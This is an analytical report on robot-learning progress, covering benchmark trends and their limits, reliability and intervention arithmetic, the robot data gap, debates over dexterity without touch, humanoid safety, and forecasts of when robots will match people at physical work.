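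One task could also hold the average down. The bottles were so far from the robot that its arms were almost fully stretched, and in 180 trials the models stood one bottle upright only six times and never managed two. If models kept scoring zero on that task, the average could not exceed 83%, even with perfect results on the other five.

The models improved very quickly over four months, and 53.9 days is a fair description of that period. But the figure can't be used to predict how capable they will be next summer.

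### How far to trust the extrapolations

The Elo scale avoids the ceiling, but its forecast still depends on how much past data the trend is based on. Yang and colleagues calculated several dates for RoboDojo's saturation. The last date in the table is March 2029, when their line through all the records, extended forward, reaches RoboDojo's median task.

| What the forecast extends | Points a year | RoboDojo saturated |
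|---|---|---|
| Best results on RoboDojo since its release | 880 | June 2027 |
| Best general capability since June 2026 | 730 | September 2027 |
| Best general capability over six months | 560 | February 2028 |
| Best general capability over twelve months | 320 | January 2029 |
| Best results on RoboTwin 2.0's randomized scenes in the 16 months after release | 200 | 2029 |
| All twelve records since 2022 | 120 | about 2033 |

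The fast forecasts use very little data. Only eight policies have set records since the bend, all within about four months. Five of them have results on just one benchmark, so estimates of their general capability depend partly on assumptions about how they would do on others.

The bend also came within weeks of RoboDojo's release, and seven of the eight record setters have been tested on it. Developers normally fine-tune a policy on a benchmark's own data before testing it, so some of the rise could come from developers tuning their policies to a new test. Fine-tuning can raise a policy's level on one benchmark far above its level on others. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97% of LIBERO trials, but its level on LIBERO is 657 points higher than on RoboDojo, and it ranks 38th overall. Epoch AI likewise warns that most robot demonstrations use robots fine-tuned for one task in one setting.

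Fine-tuning can't be the main explanation, though. The leap on RoboTwin 2.0 came more than a year after the benchmark appeared, so developers had already had plenty of time to tune for it. Astra set one of the records without any tuning.

Partial credit raises the average RoboDojo score from 10.2% to 14.3%, but when Yang and colleagues counted only complete successes, the same policy came first and the average yearly gain was slightly larger. Who runs the test can matter more than whether partial credit is counted. Three groups tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on the same SimplerEnv tasks and got 54%, 62% and 68%, with NVIDIA reporting the highest figure. The odds of success at 68% are 1.8 times those at 54%, so the gap between testers was almost as large as a doubling of capability, although some of it may be luck.

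A more serious limit is that all four benchmarks are simulated, and nobody has yet linked the scale to real robots. Even in simulation, randomizing the scenes in RoboTwin 2.0 makes a typical task about 11 times as hard, which would cut a policy's success rate from 50% to 8%. Yang and colleagues suggest adding RoboDojo's real-world tests to the scale, which would show whether the gains carry over to real robots.

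The slow forecasts already look wrong, at least for RoboDojo. The slowest has no policy reaching the median task until March 2029, but Fable's average of 65% very probably means it has already passed that point. The tasks that specialised policies do worst on are open-ended, and language models are strongest on those. Saturation therefore seems more likely in 2027 than in 2029, and it could well come before September.

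Even then, robots would still fail half the time on some tasks. Raising a success rate from 50% to 99.9% takes about ten doublings of the odds of success. That would take seven years at the average pace since 2022, or 20 months at the record pace since June. Nobody has shown that either pace holds at such high success rates. The remaining failures may differ in kind from earlier ones, such as a pen lid that shoots out of reach when the gripper squeezes it.

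### A time horizon for physical work

In software, the best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, developed by the research non-profit METR. It is the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A time horizon is easy to picture and, unlike a percentage, has no maximum.

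Nobody seems to have published a time horizon estimate for physical robot tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) lists RLBench, an older robot benchmark, among possible next steps. Its closest data to robotics is for Tesla's self-driving software, whose time horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for maths and coding at the time. The Tesla figure is weak evidence about household or factory robots because it covers one product and predates the 2026 jump in robot scores.

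The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the AI. This holds fairly well for software, but METR found that questions about longer videos were hardly any harder than questions about shorter ones. The assumption may also be wrong for physical work. Astra failed in all 50 attempts to drop a tube into a rack, which takes a person seconds, yet it often solved puzzles that would make a person stop and think.

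Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, see robotics as a great opportunity for this kind of measure but doubt that human time is the best yardstick. Even in software, they found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Robot tasks could also have ranges, not yet examined, where difficulty barely rises with human time.

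*Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark published in November, uses human times as deadlines, so it tests whether a robot acts in time, not how long a job it can handle. In a simulated hospital task, the robot has to respond to an alarm and adjust a patient's oxygen. The easiest limit is 55 seconds, the median time nurses take to reach an alarm, and the hardest is about five seconds. Another task allows 24 seconds to tighten a tourniquet, the time trained people need. This is useful because most success rates ignore speed, and robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, according to Epoch AI.

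For self-driving, METR accepts the average time between failures as a valid measure by itself. The same measure would suit a robot that folds laundry or loads a machine all day, because nobody has to estimate how long a person would take. But robots must run long enough to fail, and benchmark trials last only minutes.

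## What separates a good test score from unattended work

Benchmark scores measure very little of what a robot needs to work alone. In a benchmark, somebody resets the scene after every trial, while a robot working alone has to get through hundreds of operations in a row, deal with its own mistakes and avoid hurting anyone nearby.

### Small errors over a long job

If each step of a job succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time therefore completes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such jobs, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

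This assumes that one failed step ruins the job, but a robot that drops a sock can often pick it up again. Suppose it notices a share d of its failures and gets one more try, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × d × p.

| Share of failures the robot notices | Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 60% |
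| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| All | 99.99% | 99% |

A robot can become far more reliable without getting better at the task itself if it can tell when something has gone wrong and try again. This works only when the mistake is reversible, so it doesn't help if the robot has broken a glass.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of arms that the robot maker Neuromeka put on its own production line at a motor factory in South Korea. The arms push flexible cables through holes in a circuit board, with 0.3 to 0.6 mm to spare, and solder them. The cameras can't reliably show when a cable has caught on the board, so a force sensor under the motor detects it, and the arm pulls back a few millimetres and tries again. In just over five hours, 322 of 324 operations succeeded. The two failures happened because the software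 registered a cable as fully inserted before it was, so the arm didn't retry.

Robots run by language models need similar checks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of a grasping program that reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The model should check the camera image before moving on, and try a different grasp if the first one failed.

### How often someone has to step in

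For an employer, the number of times a person has to help matters more than the success rate. If a robot does c operations an hour for h hours, succeeds at a share q of them, and needs a person for a share u of its failures, the number of interventions is

c × h × (1 − q) × u.

Three robots with a success rate of about 99.4% show how much the other terms matter. One is Neuromeka's, and another, from the start-up DYNA Robotics, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, according to Epoch AI. The third is a parcel sorter from Ambi Robotics, which the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg co-founded. Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that Ambi's machines sorted over 100 million parcels in 22 robot-years of work and drop one "a few times an hour". The table uses three drops an hour.

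| Robot | Work | Operations in eight hours | Failures in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA | Folding napkins | about 280 | about 2 |
| Neuromeka | Inserting and soldering cables | about 500 | about 3 |
| Ambi | Sorting parcels | about 4,200 | about 24 |

Ambi's sorter fails most often because it works fastest, and human operators help when it drops a parcel. DYNA's robot ran for all 24 hours without human help, since a badly folded napkin doesn't stop it from folding the next one. Neuromeka's arms failed only twice, but a worker had to load parts and remove finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes, or 32 to 40 times in an eight-hour shift.

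All three sets of figures come from the robots' makers. Positronic Robotics ran a more independent test, the PhAIL benchmark, which compared four robot policies that the company didn't build. In the benchmark, a real robot arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and the operator doesn't know which policy is running. The best policy moved 64 items an hour and went four minutes between failures or requests for help. At that rate, there would be 120 failures or requests for help in an eight-hour shift.

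That number depends on what counts as a failure. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) includes any item the robot doesn't move in time, and each trial allowed 30 seconds per item. Operators had to make a safety stop in only 4.2% of the best policy's trials. The tests also date from spring 2026, before benchmark scores jumped.

The rule for counting interventions can change the result as much as the robot does. *Habilis-β* (2026) uses a sensible rule for its hour-long runs, counting an intervention whenever the robot fails to finish a cycle within a set time limit or an operator stops it. A maker that doubled the time limit would report fewer interventions with the same robot.

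### What robots already do by themselves

Epoch AI's review of autonomous robots sorts 14 tasks by the best evidence for any robot, whatever its shape. It excludes robots that follow a script or rely on teleoperation. For each task, it considers reliability, speed, cost and whether the skill transfers to new objects and places. It assumes no transfer unless somebody has shown it.

| Stage | Tasks |
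|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting parcels on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
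| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots do best on tasks that mostly involve moving around, because they can make small errors and still succeed. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

Even for the top category, the evidence is limited. Epoch AI estimates from interviews with roboticists that warehouse picking is over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. It infers the reliability of underwater robots from years of commercial use. Much of the evidence for household tasks comes from companies' own demonstrations. The review also seems to rate parcel sorting too low if Ambi's machines count, although Epoch AI's version of the task includes turning parcels over and flattening bags so that a scanner can read them.

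Some of the categories already look out of date. Sunday's laundry trial in 20 occupied homes brings folding close to a pilot. Neuromeka's arms have inserted flexible cables for hours on a live production line, though on an open workbench and not inside a cramped PC case. Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes strengthens the evidence that tidying skills transfer to new homes, but the transfer is not yet reliable. These results change little for cooking or furniture.

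Epoch AI also thinks that adapting a large pretrained model is becoming better than training a new one for each task in robotics, as happened in language AI some years ago. Its best evidence is a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained policy matched or beat single-task policies on nearly every task.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an even larger difference. Its pretrained policy succeeded in 52% of attempts at a set of awkward chores, while a version without robot pretraining never completed one. PhAIL's results are more mixed. ACT, a policy trained from scratch, moved 44 items an hour, while three pretrained policies moved 64, 60 and 18. Pretraining seems to help a lot when it is done well, but developers still have to collect data for each task afterwards.

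### The 100,000-year data gap

Elon Musk and NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang believe that training on enough data will turn humanoids into surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Goldberg objects that the data needed for this don't exist.

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Fifteen trillion tokens (word fragments) are roughly 11 trillion words, which would take almost 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without sleeping. Robots need recordings that combine video with the commands sent to the motors, and the largest such dataset he knew of in 2025 held about one year of data.

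Goldberg adds that at the current rate, a general-purpose robot will be ready in 100,000 years. This fails as a forecast because the rate can rise. Ten thousand robots recording around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years. The 38,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted in the first nine months of 2026 would take about eight years if they all recorded for eight hours a day. The recordings would also have to be varied, because a thousand robots folding the same towel would add little.

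It is also unclear whether robots need that much data. Language models improve predictably as their training data grow, but *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds no equally reliable pattern for robots, so nobody can calculate how many years of data would be enough. PhAIL's policies did best on spoons, the object with the most training data, but after almost six hours of demonstrations they moved only half the spoons in time.

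There are four main proposals for closing the gap without an army of teleoperators.

Simulation can produce endless data, and it works well for walking, flying and even backflips. Goldberg thinks it is unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre in the simulated contact can determine whether a real robot drops a glass. *Models Matter* (Voigt and Haddadin, 2026) cites a system trained in simulation that scored 83% on simple 3D-printed pegs but failed on electronic connectors.

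YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands. Goldberg doubts that anyone will soon be able to recover precise finger movements from flat images. But pretraining on recordings of people raised the success rate of Figure's robot almost sevenfold, which suggests that he was too pessimistic about human data in general and that such data can be useful without perfect measurements.

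Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now and recording what they do. Conventional engineering makes them reliable enough to sell, and the recordings then help them learn related skills, as when Ambi's machines went from sorting parcels to stacking them. This produces high-quality data, but slowly. Ambi took four years to collect 22 robot-years of data, nearly all of it from handling parcels.

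The newest reply is that robots can use language models. GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated arms without any robot training, so working out what to do, at least, doesn't require 100,000 years of robot data. Its failures at inserting tubes and building towers suggest that the data gap remains for fine movement. Goldberg expects data-driven methods to succeed eventually, and his argument is about when. The past year's results make a long delay less likely than it looked when he wrote.

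### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

More data may not help if they are the wrong kind. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, made this case in September 2025, after Figure and Tesla had announced plans to train humanoids on video of people doing chores. His argument has five steps:

1. Humanoids make economic sense only if they can use their hands about as well as people do.
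2. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods developed for telephones.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In one experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips.
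4. Nobody has a good way to record, store and replay touch, and video leaves it out.
5. Robots trained on video will therefore not become dexterous.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Like the humanoid makers, he has a stake in the answer. The company he runs sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids.

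The argument is weakest between the third step and the fifth, because people rely on touch but a machine might manage with something else. Brooks acknowledges that language models became fluent without the real-world experience that almost everyone had thought necessary. A reader made the same point about touch, and added that robots have nothing like the internet, which language models had to learn from.

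The argument was tested within three months. Brooks had recommended the list of chores in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which his colleague Benjie Holson chose to be too hard for robots that learn by copying demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's robots then completed the hardest chore in three of the five categories, including unlocking a door with a key and washing a greasy pan, and the second-hardest in the other two. Most chores took less than nine hours of training data, and the robots had no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible with vision and simple grippers.

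So robots can learn some dexterous tasks without a sense of touch. But the robots' average success rate was only 52%, and Epoch AI notes that the one with the key was about five times slower than a person and hadn't been tested on any other locks.

Robots are much better at fitting tight parts together when they can use force. Voigt and Haddadin spent two years on 22 tasks in which a robot arm inserts real plugs, keys and connectors. Controllers that learned by trial and error succeeded 46% of the time, counting only the better of two learning methods for each task. A controller with built-in knowledge of the arm, the contact forces and the stages of an insertion succeeded every time after less than an hour of practice per task, although it needed to know where the socket was. A camera can't show the robot why a plug is stuck, because friction and clamping leave no reliable visual trace.

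This result supports Brooks's second step, since human engineering made the difference. It doesn't isolate the value of touch, because some of the controllers that failed also received force estimates, and the experiment didn't include a large pretrained policy. It also counts against his view that robots need sensitive skin, at least for this kind of work. The successful arm had no extra sensors and relied on the torque control built into its joints. Neuromeka needed only a force sensor under the motor.

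Brooks's argument is stronger for tasks that people do entirely by feel, such as finding the right object in the inside pocket of a bag, because none of these robots has shown anything like that. His ten-year minimum is more doubtful. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids already plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. If an outside audit confirmed this and the robots paid for themselves, his minimum would be wrong. Humanoid makers can also add force sensors when video is no longer enough, and Brooks says he doesn't object to that.

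### Large walking robots near people

Brooks also raises a safety problem that would remain even if robots had perfect hands. A full-size walking robot uses strong motors to keep its balance, and if it falls, its metal legs can swing fast enough to injure someone. He advises people to stay at least three metres away.

Humanoid robots quickly become more dangerous as they get bigger, even though small ones seem harmless. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has 2³ = 8 times the mass. Brooks uses the same factor of eight for energy, but a fall releases 16 times as much because the weight also drops from twice the height.

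The established ways to protect people from robot arms in factories are to fence the arms off or to limit their speed and force when someone is close. Neuromeka's arms work without a fence. They slow down when a laser scanner detects a worker approaching and stop if the worker comes too near. Stopping makes a fixed arm safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, so makers of walking robots can't simply copy this method.

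Safety standards for industrial robots don't yet cover humanoids. In a reply under Brooks's essay, someone apparently writing for Agility, Digit's maker, said that the standards had to expand and that this work was under way. Until then, companies can keep the robots in separate work areas, which regulators already accept. The writer called 24 months a conservative timeline for a robot that could safely leave its work area in an industrial setting, which would mean September 2027. Brooks, who had once been too close to a Digit when it fell, told the writer not to expect it that soon.

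A humanoid that must be fenced off from people can still be useful in a warehouse, but it would be nearly useless in a home or a care home, where the work is next to people and sometimes involves touching them. Brooks expects humanoids to use wheels instead of legs, as Sunday's and Weave's robots already do, which would remove most of the danger of falling.

### Speed, batteries and wear

PhAIL measures how much of a robot's slowness comes from the arm and its controls, and how much from its software. A person moved 1,331 items an hour by hand but only 330 when steering the robot arm remotely, so the arm and its controls made the work four times slower. Software as good as the human operator would therefore still leave this robot at a quarter of the speed of human hands. With the best software policy in control, the arm moved 64 items an hour, about five times slower again. The gap is seven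 times on Arkhangelskiy's preferred measure, which penalises failures more heavily.

In other results, robots' speed relative to people varies widely. Amazon's Vulcan picks warehouse items at close to human speed. In an hour-long video, Figure's humanoid sorted parcels at about a quarter of a worker's speed. A robot takes about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

Epoch AI argues that long hours can make up for low speed, but a robot that runs for 20 hours a day can match a person who works eight only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower. Epoch AI gives a typical range of three to ten times slower. Neuromeka's arms are well within that limit. They averaged 172 seconds per motor including safety pauses, while experienced workers took 141 seconds, or about 169 with required breaks.

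Long hours can also make a slow robot sound fast. Voigt and Haddadin say their system could produce 150% to 200% as much per day as a human worker in four factory jobs. The arm they measured worked at 25% to 33% of a person's speed. The higher figure assumes two arms, each just as fast, running for 24 hours:

25% × 2 × 3 = 150%.

Some of the delay is thinking time, which most simulated benchmarks ignore because they pause the simulation while the policy decides what to do. *Roboclock* keeps the simulation running. Language-model agents met the easiest deadlines in up to 19% of trials with the pause, but in no more than 8.2% without it. The best result of any method without the pause was 8.3%. People steering the robot succeeded within the time limits 96% of the time, so the tasks were feasible. One language-model agent spent 78% of each trial thinking, which would be acceptable when doing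 laundry but not when a pan is about to boil over.

Batteries shorten the working day further. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, according to Epoch AI, and wheeled ones for 10 to 20 hours. 1X's NEO runs for four. To work 20 hours a day on a two-hour battery, a robot would need to recharge in 24 minutes or swap packs. If charging took an hour, it could work only 16 hours a day. Neuromeka's arms stay in one place, so they don't have this problem.

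A robot's hands may wear out before its other parts. Brooks, who has sold thousands of factory robots, wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Most factories use grippers with two parallel jaws. A hand that grasps something every ten seconds for 20 hours a day closes about 2.6 million times a year. No humanoid maker seems to have published how many grasps its hands last in customers' use, or the average time between hardware failures.

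The company Sunday reported no hardware failures in 121 laundry jobs, one of the few figures available for home robots. With so few jobs, the true rate could still be as high as one breakdown in 40, which would mean two or three repairs a year for a household that does laundry twice a week.

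## Estimating when robots will match people at physical work

No robot can yet do almost all the physical jobs an ordinary person can learn, so forecasters have to estimate from indirect evidence when one will. They can start from how long earlier robots took to develop, how fast robots' skills are improving, or how much AI might speed up research, including research on robots. The resulting dates range from about 2029 to the 2040s.

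### From past delays

Forecasters who base their estimates on past delays assume that new robots will develop about as slowly as old ones did. Brooks, the best-known defender of this approach, argues that working at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

The weakest step is choosing when to start counting. The median delay of 24 years runs from a convincing demonstration to a million working robots, and nobody has demonstrated a robot that can do nearly any job. If somebody did so in 2030, the median would put a million such robots at work in 2054, but it doesn't help predict when the demonstration will happen.

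Brooks estimates that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. This gives a rough way to estimate when robots will become capable, but the result depends on the starting year. Counting from 2012, when neural networks had their breakthrough in image recognition, gives 2022 to 2032, while counting from 2022, when RT-1 was the best robot policy, gives 2032 to 2042. A sceptic could also argue that nobody has had the key idea yet. Past delays are therefore a better guide to how long capable robots will take to spread than to when robots will become capable.

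### From the trend in robot skill

The second approach assumes that benchmark scores will keep rising and that skill on a benchmark carries over to real jobs. Yang and colleagues expect robot policies to saturate the RoboDojo benchmark around September 2027 if the recent record pace continues.

Newer results suggest that this could happen sooner. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled the simulated arms through different software:

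| RoboDojo task | Astra, direct control | Astra, new software |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a sorting sequence | 36% | 98% |
| Stack blocks as instructed | 40% | 100% |
| Sort objects as instructed | 30% | 92% |
| Pick the pictured object from a conveyor | 4% | 34% |

The model was the same, so better software around it can produce large gains within weeks. But Astra already led the public leaderboard on these tasks. Most of them depend on deciding what to do, so they provide little evidence about the precise movements Astra used to fail at.

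Robots may also need less data for each new job than they used to. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), Astra received one demonstration per task and succeeded in 46.7% of attempts. It ranked third in a comparison with eight policies that developers had trained on 6,600 demonstrations of the same tasks.

The weakest step is inferring from a benchmark score that a robot can do a job. A policy can saturate RoboDojo while failing half its attempts at each task. If it kept improving from September 2027, it would reach a 99.9% success rate in 2029 at the record pace since June, or in 2034 at the average pace since 2022. These dates would apply only to RoboDojo's simulated tasks, while an ordinary person can learn thousands of others.

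### From AI that speeds up research

The third approach assumes that AI will take over much of AI research and then speed up robot research too, so robots would improve faster than even a steep current trend predicts. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has the most detailed forecasts of when AI will take over AI research.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was already making progress at one leading company 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They based this mainly on a report by METR. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

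Neither milestone requires robots to do physical work, but Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. His reason is that remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He adds that the hardware is good enough. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so a machine under competent control can do skilled work.

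That history is good evidence about what machines can do, but weaker evidence about how fast they can do it. In the PhAIL tests, a person steering a robot arm took four times as long as a person using their hands. Even a perfect AI controller would be slowed by that arm, and human-level embodied intelligence requires similar speed to a person's. Binder proposes redesigning the work, for example by mounting tools directly on the arm. That could work well in a factory, but much less well in a home kitchen.

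Robot research may also be harder to speed up than software research, because robots have to be tested in the physical world. Suppose robots need T more years of progress at today's pace, and AI makes a share f of the research k times as fast. The remaining time is

T × (f / k + 1 − f) years.

Suppose, for illustration, that the work would take 10 years without AI's help (T = 10) and that AI makes the work it can speed up five times faster (k = 5). If AI can speed up all of the work, it takes two years. If half of the original 10 years goes on wear tests, safety trials and hardware changes that AI can't speed up, it takes six. Work starting in 2028 would then finish in 2030 or 2034.

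There is some early evidence that AI can help with this kind of work. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise tried to operate a robot dog. The team that could use Claude got more done, and faster, than the team that had only the internet.

The forecasts behind this approach change quickly, though. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed the group's dates in August. The sharp cut came three months later, after a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance even in the group's most aggressive model. The group was right to react to surprising evidence, but a date for robots based on these forecasts is likely to change again.

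### Skill first, then enough robots

A research breakthrough could make robots highly skilled before many have been built. Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how quickly factories could catch up. In an economy where machines do all the work, output can go into building more machines, including more robot workers. He found that such an economy could double its physical output about once a year using 2017 production methods.

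Growth would start slowly, because today's economy has few robots and not enough machine tools to build many more. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation to take about four. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

He expects investors to fund this because a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. That takes 1,000 hours of work, so the robot would have to save $30 every hour, day and night. If it replaces only one person who works 40 hours a week, the payback takes 25 weeks, which is still very quick.

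Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* is more cautious, because it assumes that ordinary human engineers and factory workers run the expansion. In the most comparable past cases, such as mobilisation in the Second World War, a surge in demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. A similar speed-up would make production of established kinds of robot double every 10 to 16 months.

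If robots became skilled enough in 2030, and makers were then shipping the 750,000 humanoids a year that IDC expects, output would have to double 3.7 times to reach 10 million a year. At Epoch AI's growth rates, shipments would reach that level in three to five years, between 2033 and 2035. Even under these fast assumptions, large numbers of human-level robots would arrive several years after the first.

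### Moravec's paradox

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, contrasts forecasting AI by extrapolating a trend with forecasting it from how difficult a task is. The best-known claim about difficulty is Moravec's paradox, that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but not to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. For a chess-playing robot, for example, moving a piece is harder than choosing the move.

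Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for about a billion years, and people have inherited brains that do both extremely well. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec argued that it seems difficult only because people are still bad at it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks a skill's evolutionary age alone can't explain why it is hard to automate, since animals have communicated for a very long time and computers still exchange information far faster. He adds a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have strongly helped animals survive and reproduce. As a rough test, he suggests looking at how much people vary in a skill, because they differ little at those evolution has refined. Nobody walks ten times better than average, but some people are easily ten times more productive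 at mathematical research. He therefore predicted that AI would automate mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

So far, AI has advanced further in cognitive work than in physical work. No robot works as a plumber, but, as Binder notes, AI systems have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

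Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which are bound to look like a paradox. He also warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning made it much easier within a year or two.

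Erdil's successful prediction counts against Narayanan's claim that the paradox has no predictive power, but it doesn't prove that evolution is the reason. Mathematics and code also have plentiful training data and answers that a computer can check, which would explain the same order. This second explanation fits the order within robotics better, because walking evolved long before tool use, yet robots learned to walk and do backflips in simulation before they could reliably plug in a cable.

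When robots will match people at physical work depends partly on why human hands are hard to copy. If the reason is that they evolved over such a long time, progress will probably stay slow. If the main obstacle is a lack of data and accurate simulation, robot dexterity could improve as suddenly as computer vision did.

### What goes wrong when a language model moves the arm

Researchers can now test the paradox within a single system, because the same language model decides what to do and directs the movement. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-6 Astra on 12 robot benchmarks. The model had to state the purpose of each movement, and a second copy of the model judged whether the movement had achieved it. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on about 80% of actions at first, and on more than 90% after the annotators reviewed the disagreements.

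Most failures were physical. Grasping was the most common problem on nine of the ten benchmarks that weren't designed to involve touch. Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, typically because it was slightly too high or too far to one side. On tasks such as fitting a connector into a socket, the main problem was lining up the parts.

By contrast, only 0.2% of failed movements involved an object, order or category that contradicted the model's stated intention. This is weaker evidence of good judgment than it sounds, because picking up the wrong cup would count as a success if the model had intended to pick it up. About a quarter of attempts with no failed movements still didn't complete the task, so some of the planning was probably wrong.

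The model was fairly good at correcting itself. Half of its successful attempts included at least one failed movement, and it eventually recovered from 58% of all failures. But it recovered from only about one in three alignment failures, and giving it more turns didn't help.

The paradox therefore still describes which part of the work goes wrong, but it is less useful for predicting how long the problem will last, because general models are getting better at movement too. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) let ordinary AI agents control a simulated arm by positioning a virtual gripper on a screen and checking it from several angles before moving the arm. On six tasks, including fitting a square nut over a peg, the agents succeeded 38% of the time with OpenAI's Terra 5.6, 73% with Sol 5.6 and 100% with GPT-6 Astra. None of the models had any training for the robot.

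The 100% success rate comes from only 60 attempts, so the true failure rate could be as high as 5%. Each attempt could take up to an hour, or two hours for the longest task. Even so, a stronger general model produced better physical results without anyone working on the robot.

Combining both kinds of software may also get around some of the difficulty. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra by itself scored 37.8 on a selection of RoboDojo tasks, and 62.6 when it could hand over to a robot policy trained on those tasks. The trained policy directed 86% of the movement. But adding the policy made the system worse at sorting objects, and somebody had to train it first, so this combination isn't yet a way to do jobs that are new to the robot.

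### Which forecasting record applies?

Forecasters have often expected robots too early, but recent forecasts of AI software progress have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

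Some forecasts of AI progress were far too slow. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important ones. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Much of the evidence for severe underestimation therefore comes from 2026, when progress accelerated.

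Todd's review mostly covers forecasts of what software can do, while most of the missed dates in robotics concern products, factories and customers, so the two records need not conflict. Even for software, Todd says, forecasters who expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now were correct. Although AI revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, a company can sell the same software to a million customers at once, but it has to build each robot.

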